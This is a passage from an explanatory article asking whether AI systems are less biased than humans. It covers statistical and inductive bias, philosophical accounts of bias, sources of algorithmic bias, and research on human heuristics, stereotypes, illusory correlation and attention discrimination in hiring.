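# Are AI systems less biased than humans? Mental shortcuts, prejudice and the correction of each

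## What does it mean to call a person or a machine biased?

Bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, such as accuracy, rationality or equal treatment. A departure is systematic when it leans one way instead of scattering at random. Psychologists have documented many such departures in human judgement. Researchers and journalists have since found them in computer systems that sort job applications, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or answer questions in ordinary language. Employers, courts and hospitals increasingly have to choose between human and computer judgement, or decide how to combine them, so they need to know which is less biased.

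Machines are appealing partly because they lack some human failings. The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London (2017) remark in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that a self-driving car cannot fall asleep at the wheel. They also complain that public debate about "algorithmic bias" lumps together so many different problems that the term has little coherent content. The same could be said of "bias" in people.

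### One recruiter, five problems

Suppose a firm is hiring accounting clerks, and a recruiter scores every application from 0 to 100 to predict how well the person would do the job. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the firm later learns how well every applicant would have done, on the same scale.

The recruiter's scores are eight points too high on average. This is statistical bias, the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and it may have nothing to do with who the applicants are. She also gave one application 62 on Monday and 74 on Friday, having forgotten she had already seen it. This is noise, unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same.

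When a CV opens with a famous employer, a recruiter makes up her mind in seconds and reads the rest generously. She is using a shortcut, or heuristic, which is a rule for making a judgement from only part of the available information, in this case one conspicuous feature. She predictably overrates these candidates as a result. This error is a cognitive bias, and she would make the same kind of error when judging restaurants.

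She believes, without good evidence, that people who grew up abroad are careless, and she would rather not work with them. This is prejudice, an unwarranted negative attitude or belief about people because of their group. Finally, the firm compares equally qualified applicants and finds that those with foreign-sounding names scored six points lower. This is social bias, a systematic difference between groups in how people are described or treated.

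Her prejudice might explain the six-point gap, but the gap doesn't prove that she is prejudiced. A colleague with no ill will could produce the same gap by marking down diplomas from universities he had never heard of. If the firm removes names and birthplaces from the applications, she may be as prejudiced as before without it affecting any score. A program that learned from her old scores would probably reproduce the gap, though whether something without attitudes can be prejudiced is a separate question.

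### Bias and noise in numbers

Statisticians often measure how wrong a set of estimates is by squaring each error and taking the average. This mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average estimate minus the true value. Variance, the statistician's measure of noise, is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance because each error is the sum of two differences, the estimate minus the average estimate and the average estimate minus the true value. When that sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because the differences between the estimates and their average add up to zero.

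Take an applicant whose true value is 70, and two judges who each score the file on four occasions.

| Judge | Scores | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 50, 60, 80, 90 | 70 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Consistent | 64, 66, 64, 66 | 65 | −5 | 1 | 26 |

The noisy judge has no statistical bias but is still, by this measure, almost ten times as wrong. Statisticians deliberately accept some bias to reduce overall error. For example, the textbook way to remove bias from an estimate of variance is to divide by one less than the sample size, but this often increases the mean squared error. Danks and London argue that a statistically biased algorithm can likewise be more reliable than an unbiased one when there is little data.

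A judge with a lower average error can still treat groups less equally, however. Suppose every applicant has a true value of 70, and the firm interviews anyone who scores 65 or more. A new judge gives local applicants exactly 70 and applicants from abroad exactly 60. If the two groups are equal in size, the new judge's mean squared error is 50, a fifth of the noisy judge's. Yet every local applicant gets an interview and no applicant from abroad does, whereas about half of each group gets one under the noisy judge. A firm that replaces an erratic recruiter with a consistent program could therefore score applicants more accurately on average and still shut out an entire group.

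### Why every learner needs a bias

Computer scientists also use the word in a neutral sense. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program that learns from examples needs some basis, called an inductive bias, for choosing between generalisations that all fit the examples.

Suppose a firm records only whether each job applicant has a degree, experience and a reference. There are then eight possible kinds of applicant. A hiring rule labels each kind "hire" or "reject", so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. If the firm has learned the right label for five kinds, eight of the 256 rules fit its record, because the other three labels are still open. For each of those three kinds, four of the eight rules give the label "hire" and four give "reject", so the record alone gives no reason to prefer either.

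The general result is a "no-free-lunch" theorem. A textbook section, *7.6 Limitations*, explains that for any two predictors, as many possible truths favour one as the other on unseen cases, even if one was the worst available on the training data. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-way classification problems, the same as a coin toss, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

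Learning still works because real problems have more structure than problems drawn at random from all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe this structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Random data rarely compress. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string can reproduce it is below two in a million. Real datasets, however, compress well. Neural networks, the layered systems behind most current AI, are also biased towards compressible data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, as did untrained language models. The researchers also reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks built for vision still generalised well on them.

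*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias. Restriction biases rule some answers out, while soft biases let a model represent almost any pattern but favour some of those that fit the data. It is harder to settle where this preference ultimately comes from. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a learner also needs a bias about biases, which it cannot learn from experience or evolution.

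A preference for simple rules is not neutral either, because a rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The rule "hire anyone for whom an odd number of the three facts hold" takes a large decision tree to write out in terms of degree, experience and reference. If the application form had a single box recording whether that number was odd, the rule would need only one test. Whoever designs the form therefore chooses part of the bias. A learner must favour some hypotheses over others, but that does not mean it must favour the ones that sort people by ethnicity.

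### Is bias bad in itself?

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, the philosopher Louise Antony (2022) applies the argument about learners to people. Any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, yet children master a language by about age four, and the visual system builds a three-dimensional scene from a two-dimensional image. Inborn biases make this possible by favoring some hypotheses over others, so a person without them would know less. For Antony, a bias is just a tendency, such as a bent coin's tendency to land on one side, and whether it is harmless depends on its use. The same coin that is harmless in a magician's act would be unfair in a betting game.

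She thinks the fault in prejudice lies in the environment, because faculties that pick up regularities will also pick up the ones that injustice has produced. She considers the claim that women want to be mothers, which she thinks is true and justified by the polls, but true only because unjust arrangements have shaped what women want. When the claim is offered as the reason a university has few women scientists, it suggests that the cause is something fixed in women's nature and draws attention away from the rules that make women, but seldom men, choose between family and career.

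This position leads to what Antony calls the bias paradox: if nobody can be impartial, it is unclear on what ground anyone can object to partiality. She keeps objectivity as a standard but defines it as having no stake in the result, rather than having no biases. On her view, tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking because they have a stake in what it finds.

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, keeps more of the word's ordinary negative meaning. A bias in the pejorative sense is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm that a judge treat like cases alike. Coins and dice can be biased only in a non-pejorative sense, because departing from their standard of correctness carries no blame. An obvious objection is that people make systematic mistakes that nobody would call biases. Kelly mentions systematic errors in long division, and replies that he wants to capture the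 theoretically important notion, even if it differs from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' critical review of *Bias* challenges Kelly's account with the example of a basketball referee. Whenever a defender steps sideways into an attacker's path, the referee penalises the attacker, although the rules put the foul on the defender. He does this to both teams equally often. He is biased on Kelly's account because he departs from the rules systematically, but the reviewer thinks he is merely incompetent. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, instead argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of "bias".

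The case of the referee seems less of a problem once we state the standard we are judging him by. His calls favour defenders more than the rulebook allows, but they don't favour either team. People usually call a referee biased only if he favours one team, which is reasonable, but favouring defenders is also a fault that can be corrected.

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, so the same thing can violate one standard and satisfy another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on how the gap arose and what the moral baseline should be, which statistics cannot settle.

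The three accounts differ over a program that learns from accurate records of an unfair labour market and correctly predicts that women, on average, will leave their jobs sooner. Kelly would ask whether using the prediction breaks a genuine norm, such as treating equally qualified people alike. Antony places the fault in the market that made the prediction true. Danks and London would call the program unbiased by a statistical standard and perhaps biased by a moral one, and they allow that developers might deliberately train it on data that show the world as it ought to be. Their account is the most useful for comparing people with machines because it requires critics to say which standard has been violated. Antony's remains a useful warning that accurate data do not settle whether a program is biased, but her remedy of democracy and distributive justice is too slow for a firm that has to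 hire next month.

### Where bias can enter a machine

To build a predictive model, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs closely match those outcomes. The model then scores new cases. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, its developers then use worked examples, ratings of its answers and automatic checks to shape how it responds to instructions.

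Danks and London list five sources of bias in systems like these. Training data may come from the wrong population. For example, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh will have learned that city's driving customs. Another source is algorithmic focus, their term for the choice of which information to use. The developer of a hiring model may have to choose between using a legally protected characteristic, which breaks a legal standard, and ignoring it, which may reduce accuracy. Developers often introduce bias in processing deliberately, as when they use methods that reduce the effect of chance variation in a small sample.

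The remaining sources of bias lie in how people use the finished system. A hospital's model may be used in a rural clinic with fewer resources, a setting its developers never planned for. Users may also misinterpret the output, as when a recruiter reads "resembles our past hires" as "will do well." Repairing the algorithm would not prevent this mistake.

Proxies make deciding what information a model should use even harder. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can for race. Danks and London imagine a trait that is relevant to job performance and acceptable to use, but is hard to measure and happens to correlate with gender. They leave open whether a model may use gender in its place.

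The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an earlier taxonomy, from 1996, in which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that comes from existing institutions, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* stresses that in both machines and people, bias can emerge from patterns of information processing that look innocuous, which makes it hard to spot.

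### Less biased than whom?

The claim that AI is less biased than people can't be tested until it specifies which people, which system, what task and what standard. A program might be less biased than a hurried manager but more biased than a trained panel with a fixed scoring sheet. A model built to predict sales figures and a general-purpose chatbot may fail in different ways on the same CVs, and a system that ranks those CVs evenly could still write colder letters to some applicants. Even when the people, system and task are specified, the result can depend on the standard. The judge who gave 70 to locals and 60 to everyone else does better on accuracy but worse on equal treatment, and measures of fairness can also conflict with each other.

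People still form opinions on the general question, and those opinions change with the comparison they have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered survey experiment, one whose plan is filed in advance, by Exeter's Florian Stoeckel with Ben Lyons, Adrienn Ujhelyi and Monika Kovacs. More than 11,000 people in eight European countries, surveyed through the polling company YouGov, estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, once if AI made the selection and once if human recruiters did. The order was random, and half the sample answered about humans first.

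Respondents worried less about discrimination by AI if they had just thought about human recruiters, and more about discrimination by humans if they had just thought about AI. The university reported the direction of these shifts but not their size, so they may be small. But the AI systems were the same for both halves of the sample, so the order of the two questions was enough to change people's answers.

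Labels can also make people view machines less favourably. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* that people thought less of risk assessments labelled as an algorithm's than of identical ones labelled as a human's, with the same accuracy and the same bias against subgroups. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel worries about the opposite case, in which officials who want the public to accept AI may find it easier to dwell on the failings of human recruiters than to show that a specific system treats applicants fairly.

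## How do people cope with too much information, and what errors follow?

Far more information reaches people than they can attend to, so they have to ignore most of it. In a 1971 essay, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints his illustration, in which his neighbours bought a pair of rabbits for their daughter. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Simon thought that a new information system would reduce an organisation's information load only if it absorbed more information than it produced.

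Before computers, people coped with too much information by adopting rules. Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, which leaves time to find the flaw in the salesman's argument. Like most mental shortcuts, this rule ignores relevant information, in this case the merits of the offer, so people who follow it will occasionally miss a bargain.

### About ten bits a second

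Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing runs at about 10 bits per second. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor first inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Some activities in their review run faster, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the 10-bit figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

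The senses collect far more information than people use to guide their behaviour. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. That is about 100 million times the rate that guides behaviour, a gap Zheng and Meister regard as unexplained.

The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. Which key a person presses therefore counts, but how hard they press it doesn't. Zheng and Meister say that sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze, and that the rest feels sharp because people find detail wherever they point their eyes. This is their reply to the many people who object that they see rich detail everywhere they look.

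Other measurements complicate the idea of a single speed limit. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated that people can select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits per second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people processed more information per second when a tracking task was harder, which suggests that they often work below their limit to save effort.

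Any of these figures would make it hard for a recruiter to read every CV in full. A 500-word CV holds about 2,500 bits by Zheng and Meister's reckoning and takes one to one and a half minutes to read. Two hundred CVs would take three to five hours, before she had compared any of them. She will therefore skip some of the material, and her errors will depend on what she skips.

### Selection

People can save attention by stopping their search once they find something good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and may choose among seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so he takes it without looking at the other five. If the sixth paid $20, he would miss it. A recruiter who stops at the first five acceptable candidates likewise favours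 whoever happens to be near the top of the pile.

People also tend to choose information that supports what they already think, which is called selective exposure. William Hart and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled experiments with nearly 8,000 participants and found a moderate preference for agreeable information, of about a third of a standard deviation. People evidently do read things they disagree with, but less often.

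Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he would say whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". A student who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. Both triples fit both rules, so the student could not learn from the answers which rule was right. Proposing 1, 2, 7, which breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one, would have exposed the mistake. Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule.

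Prior expectations can distort how people read evidence even when somebody else has selected it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which Chapman and Chapman showed people data on imaginary mental patients, with a diagnosis and a drawing of a person for each. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the two went together less often than chance would predict. Their error matched a piece of clinical folklore that the data contradicted. Beliefs about social groups can form in a similar way.

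Still, looking for confirming cases is often sensible. Confirming tests were useless in Wason's task because his rule was far broader than anything most people would guess. A doctor who suspects a rare food allergy learns more by testing the suspected food than by testing dozens of others. Lieder and Griffiths cite work that explains confirmation bias this way, as a strategy that suits ordinary environments but leads to errors in an unusual laboratory task.

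### Sampling

Nobody can meet every accountant or read every review, so people judge from samples. If 60% of a population has some trait, a random sample of five people will wrongly suggest that most people lack it about 32% of the time. With a sample of 25, this happens about 15% of the time.

That assumes everyone is equally likely to be sampled. If people with the trait are only half as likely to be sampled as people without it, the sample will average 30 of them for every 40 without it, and their expected share falls from 60% to 43%.

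| Sample size | Wrong majority, fair draw | Wrong majority, skewed draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | 15% | 77% |

A larger sample makes the fair observer right more often, but it makes the skewed observer wrong more often. The skewed observer will also feel more confident, having seen more cases.

People have poor intuitions about sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Fifty-three students said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The correct answer is the small hospital, because the share of boys varies more from day to day when there are fewer births. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital should have about 55 such days a year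 and the large one about 25.

In another of their problems, an urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws twelve red and eight white. Most people think the first person has much stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% is more striking than 60%. But each red ball doubles the odds of a mostly red urn and each white ball halves them, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many more reds than whites are drawn. The first person has three more, which gives odds of 8 to 1, and the second has four more, which gives 16 to 1. Training only partly protects against such errors, since experienced research psychologists also put too much faith in small samples when they relied on intuition.

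In *Beware of Samples!* (2000), Klaus Fiedler attributes errors of judgement mainly to skewed samples. He argues that people can be quite good at summarising the cases they see but rarely allow for how those cases reached them. For example, a recruiter may remember accurately how her hires performed, but she doesn't know how the people she rejected would have done, so she may never see evidence against a mistaken belief about them.

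Ralph Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac, in *Decisions from Experience* (2010), offer an explanation for why people settle for small samples when more are free. In small samples the gap between two options tends to look larger than it is, which makes choosing easier. However, small samples often miss rare events. If an outcome has a one in ten chance of occurring on each try, someone who tries the option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing it.

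### Snap judgement

People also judge strangers at a glance. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, in *First Impressions* (2006), showed participants unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second and asked them to rate traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Their ratings closely matched those of other people who could look for as long as they liked. Extra time mostly raised participants' confidence. The study shows that people quickly form similar impressions, but it did not test whether people who look trustworthy can be trusted.

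Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal came closer to testing accuracy in *Half a Minute* (1993). Observers watched 30 seconds of silent clips of each of 13 university teachers, and their ratings correlated at about 0.76 with students' end-of-term evaluations. That is impressive for so little information, but 13 teachers is a small sample, and student evaluations may themselves depend on first impressions. The study also did not measure how much the students had learned.

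Tversky and Kahneman's paper, the classic source on quick judgement, describes three shortcuts, including anchoring, in which people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

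The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median estimate was 512. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320. Multiplying the first few numbers gives a bigger result in the descending order, and students in both groups seem to have extrapolated from those partial results.

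Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After hearing a list of well-known men and women, people thought the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. Another group estimated how many different committees could be formed from ten people. Their median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct number is 45 for both, since every committee of two leaves out a group of eight, but small committees are easier to imagine.

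Representativeness means judging how likely someone is to belong to a category by how well they resemble it. Participants read about "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, and were told that the description had been picked at random from a set describing engineers and lawyers. It contained no clue to his profession. People put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% whether the set contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. With no description, they used the proportions correctly. The irrelevant details therefore made their estimates worse, which suggests that a quick chat with a candidate can make a recruiter's judgement worse too. Judgements of resemblance can also draw on social stereotypes.

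### Do the effects hold up, and does a busy mind make them worse?

Anchoring has replicated very well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) retested 13 published effects in 36 samples with over 6,000 people, and the anchoring effects were larger than in the original experiments. Framing effects, in which a different description of the same options changes people's choices, also replicated, though at about half the original size. The evidence for availability is weaker. Tversky and Kahneman supported it by showing that people think more English words begin with certain consonants, such as *r*, than have them as the third letter. Peter Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider set of letters, in German, and found that people's estimates did not follow ease of recall.

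If limited attention causes these errors, using up more of it should make them worse. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,648 people. Each participant first talked to a chatbot. Some answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare imaginary artists described in terms of one another (for example, the second gave twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much as the first) and remember the details of the fourth. As expected, the second group found the conversation much more demanding.

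Participants then made choices adapted from well-known experiments. Of these participants, 548 faced framing problems and 1,100 faced problems about the status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an option because it is the current one. The researchers measured each bias with Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions. The difference between 50% and 60% gives an *h* of about 0.2, and the difference between 50% and 83% gives about 0.73.

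| Problem | Effect after simple dialogue | Effect after complex dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Reminder about sustainability | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Budget allocation | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| College job offers | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Load clearly strengthened the risky-choice effect in a problem modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic story, where people choose between two plans. It also strengthened the effect of mentioning sustainability when people chose between public transport and a car. But the confidence intervals for that comparison overlap slightly, and it seems debatable whether responding to a relevant reason is a bias. The changes in the other four problems were too small or uncertain to show an effect of load. Biases were statistically significant in two of the six problems after the simple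 dialogue and in four after the complex one.

The evidence on anchoring and mental capacity is also mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less from an anchor, but its own study found that the grogginess of waking at night did not strengthen anchoring. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found no direct link between anchoring and scores on cognitive tests, although people with more working memory should adjust better if limited capacity is what restricts adjustment. So we can't assume that being tired or busy makes a person more prone to every bias.

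### When is it better to know less?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that mental shortcuts save effort and usually work, but can lead to severe and predictable errors. In their view, a person who uses a shortcut gives up some accuracy, and someone with unlimited time who used all the evidence properly would do better.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, deny that this trade-off is general. They argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate even when the information is free. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It works as follows:

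1. List the available cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons it got right, among those where it pointed one way or the other.
2. Go down the list until a cue separates the two cities.
3. Choose the city that the cue favours, and ignore every cue below it.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report tests on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, economics and sociology. Each method learned from half of the data and predicted the other half. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, the standard statistical method, used 7.7 and gave each an optimal weight. Take-the-best predicted the new data better, although regression fitted the known data better. Experts asked in advance had consistently guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.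 Even tallying, which counts the cues for each side and weights them equally, beat regression on average.

The explanation is variance, which also made the noisy judge of accounting clerks so inaccurate. A flexible method has many weights to estimate, and in a small sample some will reflect chance patterns. A different sample would give different weights and different predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to 30-day samples of London's daily temperatures in 2000. The more bends they allowed, the better a curve fitted the sampled days. But moderately complex curves predicted the other days best, because the most flexible ones had bent to follow passing warm spells.

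Take-the-best does not always outperform more demanding methods. In one artificial environment with unrelated cues, it did worse than a version that took account of how the cues were connected, though it did better in another where every cue was strongly related to the answer. Earlier research had found that tallying works well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are no more than about ten cases for each cue. Much hiring looks like this. A small firm may have forty past employees and a dozen facts about each, so it would probably do well to count only how many of a few sensible criteria each applicant meets.

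These contests, however, compare procedures on a computer and don't show that people pick the right rule or cues. Someone who always judges candidates by the most famous employer on their CV is following a one-reason rule, but the judgement will be poor if famous employers predict little about job performance.

Lieder and Griffiths try to explain both the successes and the errors. In their account of resource rationality, the best shortcut for a given brain is the one that maximises

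expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and effort

This can produce a systematic error without any mistake in reasoning. Suppose a first guess is 40 points off, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and an adjustment is worth the effort only if it removes more than three points. The first three adjustments remove 20, 10 and 5 points. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so a sensible person stops after three, with an estimate that is still 5 points off. The estimate always errs on the side of the starting value, a bias called anchoring. The model behind their account instead generates small random changes to an estimate and accepts some of them, but it has the same consequence. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which stopping early produces anchoring if the starting value comes from outside, and stubborn repetition if it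 comes from the person's own last answer.

The account predicts that people will think harder when more is at stake. Some experiments support this. If one of two buttons pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, people often press the first on about 70% of trials, which wins 58% of the time, although pressing it every time would win 70%. As the reward grows, they move towards always choosing the better button. But payment did not reduce anchoring in the wheel of fortune experiment. A defender could reply that people who know little about the United Nations gain nothing by thinking longer. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily supporters can fit the account to a result that seems to contradict it. Lieder and Griffiths's procedure allows researchers to revise their assumptions about the time and effort that thinking takes when a prediction fails. They describe resource rationality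 as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how closely people match it. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent.

The three views therefore lead to different advice for a hurried recruiter. Tversky and Kahneman's work implies that she should use base rates, larger samples and statistical methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton would ask how much reliable data she has, and might advise her to use fewer facts. Lieder and Griffiths would ask whether another minute on each file is worth the time. The less-is-more results seem the most useful for designing a procedure, because they identify when a simple rule should beat a complicated one, and researchers can test that on new cases. However, they concern only accuracy, not whether a cue is fair to use. One of the 20 contests was to predict which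 of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, and the cues included the proportion of Hispanic students.

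## How can a mental shortcut become a prejudice?

A recruiter who skims because she has 200 CVs to read could become prejudiced against foreigners even if she doesn't dislike them. Prejudice includes unwarranted beliefs about a group as well as unwarranted attitudes towards it, and these beliefs can come from a poor sample as well as from ill will. Nelson explains in a textbook chapter that people sort one another into categories because they can't process everything about everyone they meet.

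The way people filter information can contribute to prejudice even when they have no feelings about a group and have heard nothing false about it. Psychologists have tested this with invented groups and found that people still come to think worse of some of them.

### Rare people and rare acts

In 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had participants read 39 statements, each about something a member of group A or group B had done.

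| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good acts | 18 | 9 |
| Bad acts | 8 | 4 |

An illusory correlation is a link that people see between two things that are unrelated in the data. In one experiment, 31% of the acts by each of two groups were bad, yet participants associated bad acts with the smaller group, group B. When they had to say which group each act came from, 44% of the acts they assigned to group B were bad, compared with 34% for group A, according to figures in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello and Watts, 2019). In a second experiment, good acts were the rare ones and participants associated those with group B, so the first result evidently didn't come from a dislike of small groups.

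Hamilton and Gifford thought that rare things attract attention, so a rare act by a member of a rare group is especially memorable. Most people meet few members of a minority and see few bad acts, so this pattern of attention would tend to harm minorities. Limited mental capacity seems to matter too. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) found stronger illusory correlations in people with less working memory and in people doing a second task at the same time.

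Costello and Watts argue that the participants' inference was partly rational. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who knows nothing in advance and sees *K* bad acts among *N* should estimate the underlying rate as

(*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

This gives 9/28, or 32%, for group A and 5/15, or 33%, for group B. Group B's estimate stays closer to the starting point of 50% because its sample is smaller. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the error, but it predicts a gap of only about one percentage point, while the observed gap is ten. When Costello and Watts added random forgetting of 80% of the statements, their simulation gave 36% and 40%, a gap of about four points, which is still less than half the observed one. The rule also assumes that every possible rate was equally likely beforehand. Someone who already expects bad acts to be rare in any group has less reason to think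 worse of group B.

Costello and Watts do not think it is reasonable to keep the first impression, even if it was reasonable to form it. A person who knows that small samples distort judgement should seek out more members of the minority. In some later experiments, the illusion appeared after participants had seen a moderate number of cases and disappeared after they had seen more. Costello and Watts also cite a review of 515 studies, 94% of which found that people who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it. Part of that relationship may exist because prejudiced people tend to avoid contact.

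### Labels that save effort

Once people have a stereotype, it can save them mental effort. In *Stereotypes as Energy-Saving Devices* (1994), Neil Macrae, Alan Milne and Galen Bodenhausen asked participants to form impressions of four people from lists of traits while listening to a recording about Indonesia. Half the participants also saw a label for each person, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Some of the traits fitted the label, and the others were unrelated to it.

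Participants who saw the labels later remembered more than twice as many of the traits that fit the labels as participants who saw none, but hardly more of the other traits. They also answered about nine of 20 questions on Indonesia correctly, compared with about seven for the other group, apparently because the labels freed some of their attention for the recording. The experiment was small. Because it used stereotypes that participants already had, it helps explain why a busy recruiter would rely on a stereotype, but not how she acquired it.

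People may also falsely remember having a stereotype confirmed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes experiments in which the psychologist William Cox had people guess things about strangers. When nobody told them whether a guess was right, they often remembered being told that it was. They also kept using stereotypes after feedback that the stereotypes were inaccurate. Cox suggests that a guess that seems right is rewarding in itself, which would make a stereotype harder to give up than an ordinary mistake.

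### Reading less about some people

A recruiter's beliefs about groups can also determine which CVs she reads. Suppose she expects local applicants to score 62 on average and foreign applicants to score 55, and reading a CV usually moves her estimate up or down by ten points. She interviews anyone at 70 or above. A local applicant's CV could raise the estimate to 72, so it is worth reading. A foreign applicant's would usually raise it to 65 at most, so she doesn't read it. She therefore misses any foreign applicant whose exceptional CV would have raised the estimate to 80.

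Now suppose a landlord has the same expectations but accepts anyone at 50 or above. Local applicants will usually pass whatever their documents contain, since even bad news leaves them at 52. Foreign applicants could fall to 45, so the landlord checks them more carefully. Economists call this pattern attention discrimination. An earlier version of the study by Bartoš and colleagues calls the recruiter's market "cherry-picking", where extra attention helps applicants, and the landlord's "lemon-dropping", where it harms them.

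Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Discrimination*, tested the idea by emailing invented applications to employers in the Czech Republic and Germany and to Czech landlords. The emails contained links, so the researchers could see which recipients clicked through. In the Czech experiments, reported in their 2013 working paper, employers opened 63% of the CVs with Czech names but only about half of those with Vietnamese or Roma names. Landlords did the opposite, opening the personal websites of about a third of applicants with Czech names and about 40% of those with minority names.

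Dislike alone could explain why employers read less about minority applicants, but it doesn't so easily explain why landlords read more. The effort of reading explains both. Saving that effort doesn't create the recruiter's low expectations, but it makes them more harmful and keeps her from seeing the applications that might have changed her mind.

### Giving up on a group too early

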